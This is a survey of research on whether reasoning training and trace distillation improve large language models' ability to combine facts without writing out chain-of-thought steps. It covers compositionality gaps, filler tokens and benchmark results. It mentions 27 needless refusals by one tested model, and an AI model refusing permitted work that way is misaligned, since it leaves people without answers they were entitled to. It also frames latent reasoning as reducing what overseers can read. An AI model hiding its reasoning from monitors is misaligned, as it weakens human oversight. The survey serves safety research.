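# Whether Reasoning Training and Chain-of-Thought Distillation Improve Multi-Hop Answers Given Without Written Reasoning

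## What it means to combine facts without writing out the steps

Large language models are neural networks that generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They learn many facts from the text they train on, and many questions require more than one of those facts. For example, answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call each such lookup a hop, so this is a two-hop question, and an n-hop question requires n facts in sequence.

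*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the example question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" A model that works step by step writes that the performer is John Lennon and that his spouse is Yoko Ono, and gets the question right. If the same model has to answer immediately, it often gets such questions wrong, even when it can answer each half correctly as a separate question.

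The written steps are a chain of thought, or CoT. In a no-CoT answer, or direct answer, the first tokens the model generates are the answer itself. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but is not named in the question. A model performs latent composition if it retrieves Lennon internally and uses him to find Yoko Ono without writing his name. A model can also take a shortcut and answer "Yoko Ono" because her name and the song's title appeared together in many training documents. A correct answer reached this way is not evidence that the model combined the facts.

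Developers now put a lot of training into written reasoning, which may or may not also improve the answers models give directly. This matters for oversight. Balesni and colleagues point out that people can oversee a model more easily if it has to write down its reasoning, because they or another model can read it. A model that combines facts well without writing out the steps would give them less to read.

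### The compositionality gap

A model may miss a two-hop question simply because it lacks one of the facts. Ofir Press and colleagues, who introduced the standard measure in 2022, set those cases aside. They kept only the questions whose component facts the model answers correctly one by one, and asked how many of those it still gets wrong when it has to give the combined answer. This share is the compositionality gap:

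$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{questions with every component fact right but the combined answer wrong}}{\text{questions with every component fact right}}$$

At 0% the model combines everything it can recall. At 100% it combines nothing.

Papers use the term somewhat loosely. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) defines it in the text as a proportion of examples, but plots it relative to the examples whose hops the model solves. The choice of denominator affects the result. If a model gets both facts right on 500 of 1,000 questions, and the combined answer right on 200 of those 500, the 300 failures are 30% of all the questions but 60% of those where it got both facts right. The formula above gives the 60% figure.

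Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family, an early line of OpenAI models, on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Larger models did better on both single facts and combined questions, but single facts improved faster, so the gap did not shrink. Sohee Yang and colleagues describe that result in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) and report a similar pattern inside the network. They strengthened the model's internal recall of the bridge entity and checked whether its two-hop answer then agreed better with its one-hop answer. Agreement improved in at most 64% of cases in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, compared with 50% expected by chance, and the effect was no stronger in the 13-billion-parameter version.

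The GPT-3 result is out of date. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on four tasks with 100 examples each and found that it falls from 72% to 39% as Llama 3 grows from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and from 74% to 49% as OLMo 2 grows from 1 billion to 32 billion. The gains diminish with size, and they saw no improvement between the 70-billion Llama 3 and the instruction-tuned 405-billion version. Their prompts were ten bare input-output pairs followed by a new input, whereas Press and colleagues wrote out full questions, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that the frontier model Gemini 3 Pro answers 60% of the two-hop questions in its dataset correctly without writing out steps.

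Khandelwal and Pavlick also compare reasoning models, which had a budget of 2,000 reasoning tokens before they answered, with models that don't write out their reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini has a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 has a gap of 31%, against 41% for DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model of the same generation. Because both reasoning models could write out their reasoning, these figures don't show how either would do if it had to answer at once.

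### Two lookups in one forward pass

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers and the 70-billion version has 80. The network holds a vector for every token, called the hidden representation, which each layer updates. Within a layer, an attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP sublayer (a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position. Earlier research suggests that factual recall happens mostly in the MLP sublayers, with any one fact concentrated in a few neighbouring layers. A forward pass is one run through the whole stack, and it produces one new token.

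Information moves only upwards through the layers during a forward pass, so to answer directly, the network must finish the first lookup in a layer below the one where it retrieves the second fact. Suppose its 20th layer retrieves the fact that Lennon performed *Imagine*, but only its 10th layer holds the fact that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. By the time "Lennon" is available, the computation has already passed the 10th layer and can't use it to look up his spouse.

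Writing down the bridge entity removes this constraint. Once the model has generated "John Lennon", those tokens enter at the first layer on the next forward pass, so the second lookup can use every layer, including the 10th.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this sequence inside six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and compared queries that a model completed correctly with queries it got wrong even though it could state both facts. They used Patchscopes to read a hidden representation. This technique copies the representation into an unrelated prompt that lists things with short descriptions, lets the model continue, and checks which entity the continuation describes.

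The bridge entity was readable at the last token of the source entity ("Imagine") in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it went on to answer correctly. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge first became readable early, around layer 9 on average, and the final answer became readable at the last token of the prompt around layer 13 or 14. Biran and colleagues also traced how information moved between the two positions, partly by blocking attention between them to see whether the output changed. In most cases they detected relevant information passing from one to the other, largely through the middle layers.

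They then tried to correct the failures with a method called back-patching, which records a hidden representation at a later layer, runs the same prompt again, and inserts that representation at an earlier layer. The computation continues from there, so the model in effect uses some of its layers twice. This produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the previously failed cases, depending on the model and the token position.

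That supports the layer-order explanation, but these numbers are not enough to confirm it. Biran and colleagues counted a case as repaired if any pair of source and target layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs. The figures therefore show what a perfect choice of layers could recover, and the paper does not propose back-patching as a practical way to run a model. The timing data are also mixed. The bridge entity emerged later, on average, in failed queries than in successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

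Balesni and colleagues also argue that the order in which facts are stored across layers is not the only obstacle. If facts were stored in random layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the share should be higher in models that store some facts more than once. Direct answers should then be right at least half the time when both facts are known, but in some settings they are almost never right. Training that forced the facts into the correct layers did not help in their experiments either.

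Balesni and colleagues speculate that there is a different problem with how the network represents the bridge entity. When a model learns that Lennon performed *Imagine*, it learns to produce "Lennon" as an output. When it learns whom Lennon married, it learns to take "Lennon" as an input. To answer directly, the model must use one internal vector for both purposes, and a vector that works well for producing the name may work poorly for retrieving the next fact. Written steps also avoid this problem, because the model outputs the name and then takes it back as ordinary input. This problem and the layer-order problem may well occur together.

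### Right answers that prove nothing

A correct direct answer often doesn't come from combining two facts, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. One example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, where the bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could answer correctly without using 1984, since Johansson is American and her name must appear alongside "United States" in many documents. It could also guess a country that hosts many events.

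Simple filters catch some of this. For a query such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", Biran and colleagues also tested "The spouse of the performer is", which leaves out the song, and "The spouse of Imagine is", which leaves out the performer. If a model still produced "Yoko Ono" for either one, they dropped the query for that model. This removed between 10% and 14% of the dataset. But a model still passes both checks if it has memorised the answer to the full question and produces it only when given the full question.

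Sohee Yang and the same four co-authors later built a dataset, SOCRATES, to fix that problem. They excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, chose the relations and facts carefully, and removed cases that models could get by guessing or by matching only part of the question. This makes SOCRATES a better test of latent composition. The results depend heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models directly answered about 80% of the questions when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. The models already had the separate facts for these questions, so the compositionality gap was roughly 20% for countries and 95% for years.

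An average over such questions is therefore hard to interpret by itself, because it depends on how many countries and how many years the test contains. A training method could appear to improve composition merely because it was evaluated on easier bridges. The exclusions are also imperfect because, as Balesni and colleagues note, filtering documents at the scale of a pretraining corpus is notoriously difficult. For that reason they used invented facts, which cannot be in any model's pretraining data.

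Some correct answers are hard to classify as either composed or memorised. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge in examples that the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered correctly, using the logit lens, a method that projects a layer's hidden representation onto the vocabulary. When the model had to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, the English antonym appeared clearly in the intermediate layers. The director never appeared when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, even though it gave the right year. Which pattern appears depends largely on whether a simple shift in the model's vector space maps inputs to answers ($r^2 = 0.65$ across tasks). The presence of a readable bridge was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$).

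The logit lens detects only one kind of internal representation, so a model may have worked out an intermediate step even when the lens shows no sign of it. Still, a model might get better at answering directly by learning more of these mappings straight from question to answer, and accuracy alone would not distinguish that from getting better at combining facts.

### Training for written reasoning

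Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose final answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result. The model writes several responses to each problem, normally with long chains of thought, and a response earns a reward if its final answer checks out. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It scores each response against the others for the same problem. With $G$ responses and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, response $i$ gets the advantage

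$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and the update makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those of responses with a negative one less likely. (Limits on the size of each update keep training stable.) If two of eight responses are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Note where the credit goes. It covers every token of a successful response, so the reasoning gets reinforced along with the answer. In the ordinary setup the model never produces a direct answer during this training, so any improvement in direct answers has to come as a side effect.

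In trace distillation, a model that already reasons well writes out solutions, and developers fine-tune another model, often a smaller one, to predict those texts token by token. The learner gets feedback on every step, whereas GRPO gives one score for a whole response. If a trace says that the performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon, the training loss penalises the learner for assigning low probability to "John Lennon" at that point. Balesni and colleagues contrast this with training on direct answers, where the loss covers only the final answer and is the same whether the model composed two facts or memorised the result. Trace distillation certainly teaches a model to write the bridge entity, but it is much less obvious that it teaches the model to find and use one silently.

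Internalization deliberately trains a model to reason without writing out the steps. In the stepwise version, published by Deng and colleagues in 2024, a model first learns to solve problems with full written steps, and training then deletes those steps a few tokens at a time. For the Lennon question, the target text might shrink from a full sentence about the performer, to the bare name "John Lennon" before the answer, to "Yoko Ono" alone. The hope is that at each stage the network learns to do internally what the deleted words did. Balesni and colleagues call this a particularly successful example of internalization, but caution that its successes are in arithmetic, where a network can sometimes do parts of a problem in parallel. This isn't possible for a two-hop question, because the second lookup cannot start until the first has finished.

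*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys other methods that work without visible steps, and lists 2023 work by Deng and colleagues among those that refine a network's internal states. Some authors also use "distillation" to mean training a model to answer without writing its steps, by teaching it to immediately give the answers it would have reached after reasoning. In trace distillation, by contrast, the model still writes its steps.

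### Two measures that can move apart

In this invented example, a model can correctly state all the component facts for 1,000 two-hop questions. It gets 300 right when it answers directly and 700 right when it writes out the steps. After reasoning training, it gets 360 right directly and 950 right with written steps.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right directly | 300 | 360 |
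| Right with written steps | 700 | 950 |
| Compositionality gap, direct answers | 70% | 64% |
| Advantage of written reasoning | 40 points | 59 points |

The compositionality gap is the share of the 1,000 questions that the model misses when it answers directly, and it falls from 70% to 64%. The advantage of written reasoning is accuracy with written steps minus accuracy without them on the same questions. It grows from 40 percentage points to 59, because accuracy rises by 25 points with written steps and by only 6 without them. The model has therefore become better at latent composition, though it also loses more accuracy than before when it cannot write out the steps.

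Someone who sees only the growing advantage may wrongly conclude that the training did nothing for direct answers, while someone who sees only the closing gap may think the model now depends less on its written steps, when it depends on them more. The advantage can also shrink while the model gets worse at both kinds of answer. If correct direct answers fell from 300 to 280 and correct answers with steps fell from 700 to 650, the advantage would narrow from 40 points to 37. Results on reasoning training should therefore include both measures, and preferably the two raw accuracies as well.

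The example keeps the 1,000 questions fixed, which real training may not do. Suppose the same training also taught the model the missing facts for 200 more questions, but the model answered none of those correctly when answering directly. It would then have 360 right out of 1,200, and its gap would return to 70%, even though it answers 60 more questions directly than at the start. Deciding whether a model knows a fact also takes judgement. Yu and colleagues argue that one correct reply is not enough, because a model may fail to reproduce the fact within a longer chain. They require consistent answers across several phrasings before they attribute a failure to composition.

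## How recent frontier models answer multi-hop questions directly

Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-hop questions in a test that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published in 2026. Earlier datasets used either natural facts, which allow shortcuts, or invented facts, which models combine much less well than facts from pretraining. Greenblatt's dataset uses natural facts but chains them in ways that ordinary text is unlikely to contain.

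### Questions chained through numbers

Most of the questions start from a fact that is a whole number, such as the atomic number of an element, the age at which someone died, or how many representatives a US state sends to Congress. A second question uses that number, n, to identify the element with atomic number n, the nth US state to join the union, or the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the year 1900 + n. A further hop can lead to the state's motto, flower or number of counties, or to the prizewinner's year or day of birth. Some of those answers are also numbers, so a chain can reach four hops.

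One three-hop question asks for the state flower of the Nth state to join the US, where N is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is goldenrod. Hardly any documents will mention both Pushkin and goldenrod, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer.

To keep guessing from working, Greenblatt also chose templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and he applied the same rule to the intermediate values. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small older model that should be decent at guessing, scored very low on the two-hop questions. Greenblatt left out phrases such as "17th US president" because each appears next to one name (here, Andrew Johnson) so often that a network may treat it almost as another spelling of the name, which would leave a two-hop question with only one real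 hop.

Most of the bridges in Greenblatt's questions are therefore numbers. The best models on SOCRATES, the shortcut-free dataset described earlier, did worst when the bridge was a year. His questions are therefore probably fairly hard, though he concedes that they are not very diverse.

A reply counted as correct only if it began with the answer, so a model that first wrote "Nebraska" got the Pushkin question wrong. Greenblatt showed each model a series of solved examples in the same format before the question (few-shot prompting). For the Claude models, he also began the reply with "Answer:" and had the model continue from there (prefilling).

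He used Claude Opus 4.5 to check the questions. It correctly answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions. When it could reason first, it also correctly answered 96.8% of the full questions, and more than 95% at every number of hops. The answer key is therefore sound, and when Opus 4.5 gets a question wrong without reasoning, it can almost always recall the facts but has failed to combine them. The check covers only Opus 4.5, and GPT-4 may well have lacked some of the facts.

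### The scores

| | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

"Filler" here means the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. In his wider comparison of models, Greenblatt reports the best result with filler, five repeats of the question, or neither. Every model he tested was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

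Guessing can score almost 5%, so the three-hop results for GPT-4 and Opus 4 are hardly evidence of composition, but Gemini 3 Pro's 34% is. If each join between two facts succeeded 60% of the time, independently of the others, a model would correctly answer 36% of three-hop questions, which have two joins, and about 22% of four-hop questions. The first figure is close to Gemini's score, but Gemini was near chance on four-hop questions. Accumulating errors alone therefore don't explain the drop, and the network may not have enough layers for the fourth hop. This is only suggestive, because the four-hop questions use a different mix of templates.

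Gemini's successes and failures on individual questions are hard to explain. It answered the Pushkin question correctly but missed one that required knowing that nickel has atomic number 28, Texas was the 28th state, and the Texas state flower is the bluebonnet, although these facts seem at least as familiar as those in the Pushkin question. Greenblatt saw no strong pattern either.

He also tested models on adding facts, to follow up a prediction from January 2023. Leo Gao, another AI researcher, had hypothesised that language models would continue to do poorly at composing facts without a chain of thought, and had posted two test questions on Manifold, a prediction market. The easier question was to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder question was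 to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never got it right.

Greenblatt then built larger sets of both kinds:

| | Opus 4.5, five repeats | Gemini 3 Pro, with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Give the sum of two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
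| Name the element with that atomic number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

The second kind of question adds only one lookup, from a number to an element, and Opus 4.5 can recall those facts. A network can retrieve the two facts in a sum at the same time, but it must finish the addition before it can look up the element. Opus 4.5 scores 78 points lower on these questions. The two sets don't use exactly the same facts, but a difference that large must come mostly from having to do the steps in order.

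Long chains are much less of a problem when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop that listed every possible entry, so it only had to match text. With the problem and the tables repeated, it answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and got more than 75% of the four-hop questions right. This fits the layer-order explanation, because every layer can use attention to look something up in the prompt.

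### Why meaningless tokens can help

Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question nearly doubled Opus 4's two-hop score, even though they contain no information about it. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so if the answer must immediately follow the question, only the last few positions have access to the complete question, and most of the computation has to happen there. The numbers add hundreds of positions that can attend to the complete question, and the position that produces the answer can attend to all of them.

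Filler lets the network do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't add depth, so it can't get around the layer-order problem as a written bridge does. Repeating the question has a similar effect on scores, possibly because the model can draw on the whole question from the first word of the second copy.

Two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than without it on common benchmarks, according to earlier work cited by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two newer large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to find a letter in two hops, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana (Chandigarh, so "h"). Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. These scores aren't comparable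 with Greenblatt's, because a letter is much easier to guess than a prizewinner.

They applied the logit lens to the filler positions. On letter questions that the models answered correctly, the bridge was among the top two decoded words 67% of the time for DeepSeek V3 and 62% for Kimi K2. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, the first value appeared early in the filler and the second later, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both values still appeared but the sum did not, so it had recalled both facts but failed to combine them.

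A readable value might play no part in the answer, so Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses what it computes over the filler. They took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts (for instance, Mozart's age at death plus 93) and copied the stored attention data for the filler positions from the first question into the second. With 100 dots as filler, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The models evidently use at least some of what they compute over the filler. However, these tests involved addition and equations, and the second lookup of a two-hop question may work differently.

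Some of the benefit of filler may be unrelated to the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had Qwen3-235B multiply numbers while they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything earlier, including the numbers. Filler still helped. They suggest that it may also change how attention is distributed, or shift the position of the answer. They tested multiplication with no solved examples in the prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain on multi-hop questions has the same source.

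The wording of the prompt seems to matter little. Greenblatt usually tells the model that the filler numbers give it extra space to process the problem, which could itself encourage better answers. He tried calling them "distractor tokens" instead. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Opus 4.5 scored 51.1% with either description, 50.4% with unexplained filler, and 45.2% without filler.

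### Doubts about the Gemini scores

Gemini 3 Pro has the best results in the test, but they are the least certain because Google offers no way to switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by prefilling the reply through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. He also showed the model 20 solved examples, which made it reason much less often, and marked any reply that came with reasoning as wrong.

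This procedure could make the scores too low, because Gemini loses credit whenever it reasons and doesn't normally encounter prefilled replies. A more serious concern is that the scores could be too high, because Gemini may have sometimes reasoned without OpenRouter passing the reasoning on. Greenblatt puts the chance that something like this significantly inflated the results at a bit less than 10%. He limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and the scores hardly changed when he raised the limit.

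The four-hop questions are better evidence. A model that reasons first should get most of them right, as Opus 4.5 does. If Gemini had used hidden reasoning on, say, a third of all questions, it should have got around a third of the four-hop questions right, but it scored near chance. Hidden reasoning could still explain the two-hop and three-hop scores if Gemini used it mainly on shorter questions, but that seems unlikely.

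Reasoning has become harder to prevent in newer models. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on arithmetic without written steps. Three of them (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5) don't accept a prefilled reply, so the researchers could only turn reasoning off in the settings. They warn that the results for these three may reflect selection effects. On problems with five to seven nested operations, GPT-5.2 scored 23.2% without filler and GPT-5.5 scored 99.8%. That could be a huge improvement in direct calculation, but a difference in how the two services handle requests could also contribute. The researchers present their table as evidence of filler's effect within each model and advise against using it to rank models.

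### Models released in 2026

As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated Greenblatt's n-hop test, although his question-generating code is public. Most published measurements of 2026 models without written reasoning cover related skills. Baherwani and colleagues found that counting to 100 raised Opus 4.6's arithmetic score from 61.7% to 91.7%, by far the largest gain in their comparison. Brauer and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, on adding two facts and on systems of equations.

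One informal test does cover multi-hop questions. In it, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, reached its limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one fact was somewhat rary, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol reached its limit at two to three. The questions differ from Greenblatt's, so the results can't be added to his table. But if the results hold up, four hops is no longer a barrier.

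The person who ran that test leans towards looping as an explanation. A looped transformer passes its representations through the same layers more than once before producing a token. As with back-patching, a bridge entity that emerges late in the first pass is then available to the early layers in the second. If looping explains Astra's improvement, the improvement came from a change in architecture and is little evidence about the effect of reasoning training.

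Looping alone may not be enough, however. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained small models on an artificial corpus and tested them on two-hop questions whose bridge entities had appeared in no two-hop training example. When they trained a looped transformer to predict every token, as developers train language models, it answered almost none of these questions. They then designed looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second round as an ordinary input token. Two of the three variants answered almost perfectly, but only when trained to predict just the answers. With training on every token, accuracy rose and later fell, although the model could still recall both facts.

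### Newer models differ in more than reasoning training

GPT-4, released in 2023 before developers trained models heavily on written reasoning, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro, which had that training, scored 60%. This comparison doesn't show that the training caused the improvement, because nearly everything else also changed between the two models.

Anthropic's Opus 4 did better on the n-hop questions than its successor, Opus 4.5, although reasoning training remained common between the two releases. Opus 4.5 costs less to use, so it may be a smaller network, but Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes. When asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, however, Opus 4.5 answered reliably without help, while Opus 4 needed solved examples or repeats of the question.

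The choice of facts matters even more. Greenblatt made a second set of two-hop questions from facts he considered more prominent, leaving out the award winners and keeping the states and elements. Opus 4 scored 31% on the main set and 52% on this one, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, so Gemini's lead shrank from 29 points to one. He tentatively suggests that Gemini knows award winners particularly well. The solved examples in the prompt also changed, and Gemini's results may be erratic. Even so, most of the difference between these two models on the main set could come from how readily each recalls certain facts rather than from reasoning training.

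Model size is another possible explanation. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the compositionality gap shrinks as Llama 3 and OLMo 2 grow, and Balesni and colleagues note that the difference between answers with and without written steps may be narrowing with scale. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which have 671 billion and a trillion parameters, answered 61% and 69% of the two-hop letter questions directly, respectively, though neither went through reinforcement learning for chains of thought. Some of that may be guessing, and both models may have seen plenty of reasoning text in other stages of training. Still, models can do a fair amount of latent composition without reinforcement learning on reasoning.

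Models also don't need reasoning training to benefit from filler, since both of these models did. The earliest model in which Greenblatt found a measurable gain from repeating mathematics problems is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic released in early 2024, before it offered reasoning models.

The Kimi models provide the best support for the view that reasoning training improves direct answers. Moonshot AI followed Kimi K2 with the reasoning-trained Kimi K2.5, which Brauer and colleagues made answer directly by prefilling an empty thinking block. Without filler, K2.5 added two facts correctly 39% of the time, against 27% for K2, and solved 31% of the systems of equations, against 18%. But the two models differ in other ways besides reasoning training, and neither task is a chain of lookups. For two-fact addition, the researchers ran a compressed version of K2, which may have lowered its accuracy.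 The experiment tested the effect of filler and can't show which part of K2.5's training produced the higher scores.

### What pretraining alone produced at 8 billion parameters

Another approach is to measure models before any post-training. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text, and tested them without any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The largest had 8 billion parameters and cost roughly $100,000 each to train.

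The two-hop task puts all the facts in the prompt. Three sentences give the birth years of three people. Three more sentences state that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The question asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. The model has to follow the link from one person to the other and then read off the year. Picking one of the three years at random scores 33.3%.

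The models could easily do the single step. Given five people's birth years and asked for one of them, every model scored at least 99%. On the two-hop version, all of them stayed within 5 points of guessing except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50%. If those models guessed whenever they failed to follow the link, 50% means that they followed it on only a quarter of the questions:

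$$p + \frac{1-p}{3} = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.25$$

Even this advantage mostly disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text between the sentences. The results were similar for other attributes, such as cities and college names, and for different wordings of the question.

These models are strikingly weak at a task that requires no stored knowledge, whereas Opus 4.5, with repeats, followed three links perfectly when Greenblatt supplied the facts in tables. Reasoning training may explain this gap between an 8-billion-parameter base model and a finished frontier model. But more parameters and more data might have been enough to close it. A trillion tokens is little by current standards (Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 times as many), and the first signs of success appeared only in the largest transformers.

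Allen-Zhu favours a third explanation, the type of text in the pretraining data. He argues that post-training mostly sharpens abilities the base model already has, and recommends mixing simple multi-hop examples into the data well before the first trillion tokens. He bases this on earlier controlled experiments with other skills, and didn't train any of the 64 models on such a mixture. If he is right, developers who put more reasoning text into pretraining could improve direct answers from one generation to the next without reinforcement learning.

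## Models with different post-training compared at equal factual knowledge

A model may get better at multi-hop questions because it has learned more facts or recalls them more reliably. Yu and colleagues tried to control for this when comparing open models with different post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). Among three models that recalled facts almost equally well, the rate of failure to combine two facts ranged from 0% to 47%. They attribute the best result to reinforcement learning and the worst to distillation on reasoning traces.

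The standard prompt instructed every model to write one to four sentences of reasoning before answering, so these results do not measure direct answers. The study is still relevant here because it trains the same model in several ways, and because readers could easily mistake its results for evidence about latent composition.

### Two filters for factual knowledge

The main benchmark has 390 questions about 79 historical facts, such as the invention of the telephone in 1876. Each question requires the model to compare the dates of several events. A question's depth is the number of facts needed to answer it.

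The first filter checks that the model knows each fact reliably. Yu and colleagues ask about the fact in four different wordings, and it counts as stable only if the model is right every time. The second filter asks each sub-question in isolation, in the form in which the main question uses it. A question stays in the comparison only if the model passes both filters for every fact involved. Residual composition failure is the share of the remaining questions that the model still gets wrong:

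$$R(d) = \frac{|E_d|}{|G_d|}$$

Here $G_d$ is the set of questions at depth $d$ that pass both filters, and $E_d$ is the subset with a wrong final answer. This is the compositionality gap with a stricter test of knowledge. Yu and colleagues report that the stability filter removes 15% to 44% of the questions that pass the sub-question filter, and that keeping them would raise the overall failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model. Unreliable recall therefore explains some, but far from all, of the failures that would count as composition failures under a looser test.

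The filters also removed all three base models (models straight from pretraining). Qwen2.5-7B gave stable answers to 14.2% of the fact questions, Mistral-7B to 5.1%, and Llama-3-8B to none. The prompt is a more likely cause than a lack of knowledge, which is Yu and colleagues' explanation. The prompt gives chat-style instructions and requires a particular set of tags, which base models have not learned to follow, and it is hard to believe that Llama-3-8B knows none of these well-known dates.

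Base models can recall facts well when the prompt suits them. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes an entry in a competition for listing facts from memory. The base model scored 0.6836 when it continued a text, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.5681 through its chat interface. A better prompt might have let Yu and colleagues compare Qwen2.5-7B with its instruction-tuned version, which would have been one of the most useful comparisons in their study.

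### How the models scored

The first two rows below show Yu and colleagues' label for each model and how reliably it recalled the facts. The other rows show residual composition failure on the depth-2 questions and on three other tests from the appendices. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model towards responses that people prefer.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepHermes-3 |
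|---|---|---|---|
| Label | RLVR | RLHF | Trace distillation |
| Fact stability | 87.7% | 89.9% | 88.0% |
| Depth 2 | 0% of 17 | 12% of 25 | 47% of 19 |
| Short chains | 0% of 360 | 10.8% of 360 | 16.4% of 360 |
| Harder short chains | 3.4% | 50.4% | 40.2% |
| Science and history | 21.0% of 100 | 26.5% of 98 | 23.9% of 88 |

The main result, in the depth-2 row, is based on very few questions. Qwen2.5 got three wrong and Qwen3-8B got none. If three wrong answers were distributed at random among the two models' 42 cases, all three would be Qwen2.5's about a fifth of the time, so this difference could easily be luck. DeepHermes got nine wrong, which is too many to attribute to chance.

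The DeepHermes result is odd, though. All the depth-2 questions ask which of two events came first, and the events are always more than 50 years apart. Yu and colleagues call these questions trivial for a model that knows both facts, and included them as a check on the filters. DeepHermes did hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing, even though it knew both dates and could write some reasoning before it answered.

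Some of its errors may have been refusals or badly formatted replies. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures from the short-chain test and the science and history test, and found that 70 were format or scoring problems and 27 were needless refusals.

The larger tests don't support the claim that the trace-distilled model is the worst at combining facts. It scored less than 6 points below the RLHF model on the 360 short chains, and above it on the other two tests. Yu and colleagues' figures contradict their statement that the order of the models stayed the same on the science and history questions. Qwen3-8B comes first in every row, with a very large lead on the harder short chains.

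The scoring adds more uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer matched the answer key. One of the researchers checked 225 of its decisions and found that it had accepted 24% of Qwen2.5's correct answers, against 72% of DeepHermes's. That sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so the judge should do better on the full benchmark. But if it rejects correct answers more often when they are written in one model's style than in another's, it could change the models' ranking. The main analysis of the judge's errors left out Qwen3-8B.

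### Greater depth and faulty questions

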